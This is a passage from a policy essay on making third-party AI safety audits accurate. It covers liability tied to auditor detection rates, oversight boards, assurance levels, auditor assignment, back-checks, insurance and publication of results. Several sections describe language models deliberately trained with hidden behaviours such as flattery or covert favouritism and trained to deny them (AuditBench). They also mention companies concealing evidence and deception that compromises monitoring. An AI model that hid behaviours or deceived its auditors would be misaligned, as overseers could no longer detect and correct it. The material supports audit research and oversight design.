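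In the earlier worked example, the hospital got the same blame protection, s, from a good audit as from a useless one. Suppose that a court instead gives more protection when the auditor has a better record of finding flaws, so that s = 0.75d, where d is the detection rate. An auditor who finds nothing then gives no protection, and one who finds half of all flaws cuts the blame for a missed flaw by 37.5%. The hospital's expected cost becomes

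p × (dK + (1 − d) × b(1 − 0.75d)H).

The other numbers stay the same: a 5% chance of a flaw, harm of 1,000, a hospital share of 0.4 and a repair cost of 150, with sums in thousands of dollars.

| Detection rate | Cost to the hospital, same protection from any audit (s = 0.75) | Cost to the hospital, protection that grows with accuracy (s = 0.75d) | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
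| 0.5 | 6.25 | 10 | 28.75 |
| 0.9 | 7.25 | 7.4 | 11.75 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

When the protection an audit provides depends on its accuracy, an audit that detects nothing goes from being the hospital's cheapest option to its most expensive, no better than having no audit. The hospital's cost is lowest at a detection rate of about 92%, but is only slightly higher with a perfect audit.

The rule works less well when repairs are expensive. If the repair costs 300, the hospital's cheapest choice is an auditor who finds only two-thirds of flaws. A pass mark would work better. Suppose the court gives no protection if the auditor's detection rate is below 90%, and the full 75% if it is 90% or more. The hospital then chooses a 90% auditor even with the expensive repair, because this costs it 14, compared with 20 for no audit. But the pass mark depends heavily on whether somebody can tell a 90%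 auditor from an 80% one.

### Who could measure accuracy

A court sees one audit, after something has gone wrong. It may be able to tell whether the auditor ran the tests it described, but it can't calculate a detection rate from a single case. The buyer and the auditor both gain from a flattering rate. Insurers have a reason to want an accurate one, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they can't see which models their customers run, or whether the safety controls customers describe exist.

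The job therefore needs a body that neither buys nor sells audits and can examine many auditors' work. Two proposals for AI borrow from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The US Congress created the board in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board, within a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. It would set the scope and standards of AI audits, vet the people who get access to companies' systems, and discipline auditors who break the rules. It could also make companies change auditors periodically. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors", which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its methods would include having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

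Evidence from accounting suggests that inspecting auditors can improve audit quality. Raji and colleagues cite research in which auditors that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could inspect did better work than those it couldn't, who mostly audited foreign companies, though the two groups also differ in other ways. Other research they cite found that the inspections improved quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

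An oversight board could also do harm if very detailed standards encouraged auditors to follow checklists instead of developing their judgement, or if the industry came to control the board. Brundage and colleagues would give many of the seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, and let several governments appoint members. A board that scored auditors on their findings would also need fewer rules about their methods.

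### Levels of assurance

Until somebody publishes detection rates, a court needs a rougher guide to how much an audit could have found. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months to test a system from outside, read some private documents and interview key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between written policy and practice |
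| 2, moderate | Several months with deeper access, including samples of training records and details of past incidents | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with short-notice inspections and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

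They recommend the first level for all developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

The levels would make it harder for a company to present three weeks of outside testing as a full audit. But they describe what an auditor could see and do, and an incompetent auditor with full access would still miss a lot. If courts based protection on the level alone, a company could buy a long, expensive audit from an auditor unlikely to find anything. A safer rule would use the level to set the maximum protection available and the auditor's measured accuracy to determine how much of it the company gets.

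### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

If a third party assigns the auditor, the company can't choose a lenient one, and auditors gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this, although it tested assignment only in combination with other reforms.

Assigning auditors would differ greatly from American practice. Raji and colleagues compared 13 American audit schemes, covering products from children's toys to organic food. In every scheme that used private auditors, the audited organisation chose and paid them. Regulators chose the auditor only in schemes where public officials did the auditing.

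A random draw might assign an AI company an evaluator who knows nothing about biological weapons, or one with ties to a competitor. To prevent this, the board could draw only from evaluators with the right expertise and let the company object to a conflict of interest, but not to an evaluator's past conclusions. A new evaluator also needs time to understand the company, so draws should be infrequent. If every evaluator gets the same share of the work, none can win business by being better, so the board could give accurate evaluators more places in the draw.

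Assigning auditors also requires a source of money that the company doesn't control. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use AI for high-stakes work as possibilities. They don't recommend any of these because there is so little evidence about how well each works, and they call for urgent research. They think even a small levy could pay for many more audits. They estimate that a moderate audit costs $1 million, so auditing six companies twice a year would cost about $12 million.

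Whoever controls a common fund may also have an interest in the audit results. A government that wants its own AI industry to succeed could cut the audit budget after an embarrassing report. Setting the levy several years in advance and drawing money from more than one source would make this harder but not impossible.

### Back-checks and flaws with known answers

Back-checks should be affordable where a second evaluator can repeat an audit's tests. If re-running tests costs about as much as running them the first time, repeating a random 20% of the tests in a $1 million audit would add roughly $200,000. But two evaluators can miss the same problem, so the board also needs some cases whose answers it already knows.

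*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make such cases. The researchers trained 56 versions of an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

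With ordinary chat access, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58%, while the worst lowered it to 22.3%. One set of planted flaws can therefore reveal large differences between methods, although these figures are for an AI investigator using a small model, not for professional evaluators.

A single detection rate can mislead. One tool raised the number of attempts in which the investigator found excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 to 41, but lowered the number in which it found a behaviour related to animal welfare from 60 to 37. A board should therefore publish a separate score for each kind of flaw, and a court should look at the score for the kind that caused the harm.

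The planted flaws need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Seven passed. A board that used the other six would penalise auditors for failing to find behaviour that the models barely showed.

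The number of planted flaws also matters. If the board plants 20 and requires an auditor to find 18, an auditor who catches 80% on average will pass about a fifth of the time, and one who catches 90% on average will fail about a third of the time. Planting more flaws and setting the pass mark a little below the 90% target would together reduce both errors.

Auditors may get good at finding planted flaws without getting better at finding natural ones. The board could limit this by changing the planted flaws often and keeping them secret. It could also test auditors on natural flaws. When a company finds and fixes a serious flaw on its own, the board could give auditors the old version of the model and see who finds the flaw.

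### Paying for accuracy

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) used a mathematical model to show how paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch could fail to reward good auditing. In their model, 50 auditors each choose whether to invest in good methods, and 50 AI companies each choose whether to develop AI safely. Unsafe companies develop faster but risk a disaster. The government makes every company use an auditor but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. In the main case, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and makes it slow down, while a bad auditor never catches one. Good methods cost an auditor 1 unit more than it earns from clients, and the government pays 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught.

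The crucial assumption is that companies see how good their auditor is before deciding how to behave. In the most important case, companies act safely if the auditor is good and unsafely if it is bad.

| Auditor's profit | Invests in good methods | Does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Government pays unless the auditor misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

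An auditor paid per catch loses money by investing, because its clients become safer and it has nothing left to catch. So auditors stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. If the government instead pays every auditor 1.2 units and takes the money back after a miss, only a good auditor keeps the money. In simulations where auditors and companies copied whichever of their peers were doing better, payment per catch had a negligible effect on safety. Taking the money back after a miss led many auditors, though not all, to invest.

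This result has limits. Good auditors had less effect when the simulated market had only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number developing the most advanced models. If the payment was too high, auditors slowed down companies even where the risk was low. Above all, the government has to find out when an auditor has missed something. In an earlier version of the paper, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) suggested that a government or another independent observer could estimate detection rates from the reliability of existing audits, but acknowledged that these estimates might come too late.

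Planted flaws would help with both problems. They would give auditors something to catch however well the companies behaved, and the board would know at once when an auditor missed one. The Gujarat bonuses also avoided the trap, because they rewarded readings that matched the back-checks, whether or not the back-checks showed a violation.

Auditors paid for each problem they catch could also fake or exaggerate problems, as Bova and colleagues mention. AuditBench counts an attempt as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses is right. This rule is reasonable for comparing tools, but an evaluator paid by it would list every fault it could think of.

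To discourage false alarms, the board should include models without planted flaws and ask the auditor how likely each model is to have one. It can then set a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model has a planted flaw and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an auditor believes there is a 70% chance that a model has the flaw. If it reports 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The expected penalty rises to 0.30 if it claims to be certain of the flaw and to 0.70 if it declares the model clean. Under this rule, known as the Brier score, the auditor minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes.

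### Fixed terms and other business

An auditor on a fixed-term contract can't lose the client before the term ends by delivering bad news. If the contract is also non-renewable, the auditor has no reason to be more lenient with the company as the end approaches, unless it hopes to sell the company something else or its staff hope for jobs there.

The research on changing auditors is mixed. Raji and colleagues describe a study of American accounting that found few benefits from replacing the partner in charge of an audit, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change. A new partner may notice what the old one had stopped questioning, but frequent changes waste what auditors learn about a company. A single term of about three years would be a compromise, though nobody has established the best length for AI audits.

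The evidence is better for banning auditors from selling other services. Monika Causholli, Dennis Chambers and Jeff Payne reported in 2014 that financial auditors did worse work for clients willing to buy other services from them later. Kevin Murphy and Tatiana Sandino found that pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold other services. Raji and colleagues mention one exception, a study in which the chance to sell other services did not affect the quality of expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

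A strict ban could leave too few evaluators, since some specialist firms also do research for AI companies. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions become concerned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's income. A firm with four possible clients could hardly stay below that threshold. The board could allow exceptions if it published them. The rule should also cover evaluators that depend on a company's products, as Accenture does on Anthropic's.

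### Liability and insurance

The risk of paying investors appeared to make auditors stricter when companies first sold shares. But an AI evaluator with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, whether an accident costs $10 million or $10 billion.

Liability could also drive good evaluators away. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outsiders are most useful, because the possible damages are so much larger than their fees. An evaluator might also fear that the company would sue if an honest report lowered its share price.

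Auditors who stayed in the market might behave like doctors who practice defensive medicine. They could run customary tests that add little. To avoid blame for missing something, they could also attach a warning to every model, which would make the warnings useless to readers.

A legislature could reduce these problems by making evaluators liable for careless or dishonest work, but not for every flaw they miss, and by capping damages at a multiple of the fee. It could also protect evaluators from lawsuits over critical reports made in good faith. The AI company should remain liable for the rest of the harm, so that victims can still sue for losses above the cap. Counting false alarms against evaluators' accuracy scores would discourage those who stay in the market from warning about everything.

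The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes relying on insurers instead. If AI developers had to carry liability insurance, insurers would lose money by underestimating risks, so any insurer that hired auditors would want accurate ones. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives an example from commercial property, where rising premiums in disaster-prone areas led owners to make improvements such as new roofs.

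Insurance for AI may not work as well. Tomei and colleagues point out that businesses in many industries use the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once. They think cyber insurance has still encouraged better security. CSIS is less positive because the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers told insurers about their security.

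Insurance policies also cap payouts. An insurer that will pay at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers would therefore be better suited to fund audits of a hospital's stroke model than tests of whether a model could help someone start an epidemic.

Some of the support for insurance comes from people who would sell it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists an AI insurance company among the funders of the institute that Miles Brundage founded.

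### Publishing results and acting on them

To stop companies from burying bad reports, Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audit reports, with summaries available to the public or to people with an approved reason to see them. If the board also recorded the start of each audit, readers could see which audits never produced a report.

In the research that Raji and colleagues review, publishing food inspection results sometimes improved businesses' compliance and sometimes had no effect. Restaurant grades became inflated and took up inspectors' time. Publishing auditors' own records looks more promising, since auditors who had received public recognition for accuracy did more accurate work, particularly when they had conflicts of interest.

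Publishing audit findings can also make buyers afraid to look for faults, as New York City's hiring law suggests. The PCAOB partly addresses this problem by keeping certain defects in an audit firm's work confidential if the firm fixes them within 12 months. An AI board could do the same for faults that pose no immediate danger, with a much shorter deadline. Companies would then be less afraid to find faults and have a stronger reason to fix them.

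Companies should also have to disclose when they dismiss an auditor. Listed American companies must already announce a change of auditor promptly and describe any serious disagreement with the old auditor, which must state whether it agrees with their account. These rules give investors a warning, although they did not end opinion shopping, as the dismissals Lennox studied show. Similar rules would cost an AI company almost nothing.

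None of this helps if the company ignores what the auditor finds. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. Apollo is itself an evaluator and has an interest in evaluators gaining power, but the Gujarat results also support this argument, because pollution fell mostly at factories that faced severe penalties. A duty to respond would require the company to fix each serious fault, restrict the system, or explain in writing why it disagrees.

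Companies could answer findings with empty paperwork, and evaluators could demand expensive repairs for faults that don't exist. The board would therefore have to decide disputes over the most serious findings, and the evaluator would have to retest repairs. No experiment has measured how much a duty to answer findings adds to an AI audit.

### Rare disasters, scarce experts and secrets

Auditors can build almost no track record on the worst risks. Suppose one audit in a thousand involves a model that will cause a catastrophe. An evaluator that does ten audits a year would encounter such a model about once a century, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that it can catch one. The board can score the evaluator on planted flaws and on smaller incidents that might have been early signs of something worse, but nobody knows how well skill at finding these predicts skill at preventing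 a catastrophe.

The safest response is to limit legal protection to the kinds of harm on which the board has been able to score auditors. A company whose evaluator is good at finding biased hiring decisions should get no legal protection for this if its model helps somebody build a weapon. Audits for catastrophic risks would still provide useful information, but they wouldn't shield the company.

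A shortage of evaluators makes almost every instrument harder to use. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people, including those in government institutes, worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Choosing an auditor by lot, for example, offers little independence if the draw is among three organisations whose staff all know one another.

Universities could supply some of the missing people, especially for back-checks, which need less knowledge of the company than a full audit. Training might help too. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made their inspections more accurate and consistent.

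AI companies also have real secrets to protect. Every third-party audit scheme that Raji and colleagues compared still gave auditors some access to private information, so secrecy is a reason to control access rather than refuse it. A company can let evaluators test a model on secure computers without being able to copy it. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, though only on small models not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. The board could publish an evaluator's score and conclusion while keeping the evidence confidential.

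### An arrangement for one AI company

Imagine a company that is about to release a new model and worries about cyberattacks by its users. It pays into an industry fund. The oversight board draws an evaluator from those with computer security expertise, and the fund pays $1 million for a moderate-level audit. The evaluator serves for three years, sells the company nothing else, and doesn't depend on its products.

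The board gives the evaluator 100 altered copies of the model, half with planted flaws, and scores its answers. A university team repeats a random fifth of the evaluator's other tests. The evaluator gets 80% of its fee regardless and can earn the rest through accuracy.

The evaluator publishes its conclusion, and the board settles arguments over what the company may remove. The company has 30 days to respond to each serious finding. If the company is later sued over a cyberattack, it is presumed to have taken reasonable care only if its evaluator met the pass mark for that kind of flaw and the company gave full access and acted on the findings.

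| Part of the arrangement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Assignment, central payment and back-checks together | A randomised experiment on pollution audits, which did not separate their effects |
| Bonus for accuracy | A jump in reported pollution when the Gujarat bonuses began, and the mathematics of the scoring rule |
| Planted flaws | Tests of an AI investigator, but not yet of professional evaluators under contract |
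| No other business with the company | Mostly consistent studies of accountants and pay consultants |
| Three-year term | Mixed studies of accountants. The length is a guess |
| Published conclusions | Mixed studies of food inspections and some evidence on auditors' reputations |
| Duty to respond | Reasoning, helped by evidence from Gujarat that penalties matter |
| Legal protection that depends on the evaluator's score | Reasoning from the worked example |

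The legal protection is the part that would give a company afraid of blame a reason to want an accurate evaluator, but it has the weakest evidence. Connecticut might be able to test it. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the state's new pilot scheme can approve up to five private organisations, whose certificates will help companies in court without shielding them completely. The state could score each organisation on finding planted flaws for two years before telling courts to rely on the scores, and compare the results with faults later found in the systems it had certified. If the highest-scoring organisations had missed as many real faults as the others, the scores would not be good enough to decide who gets protection.
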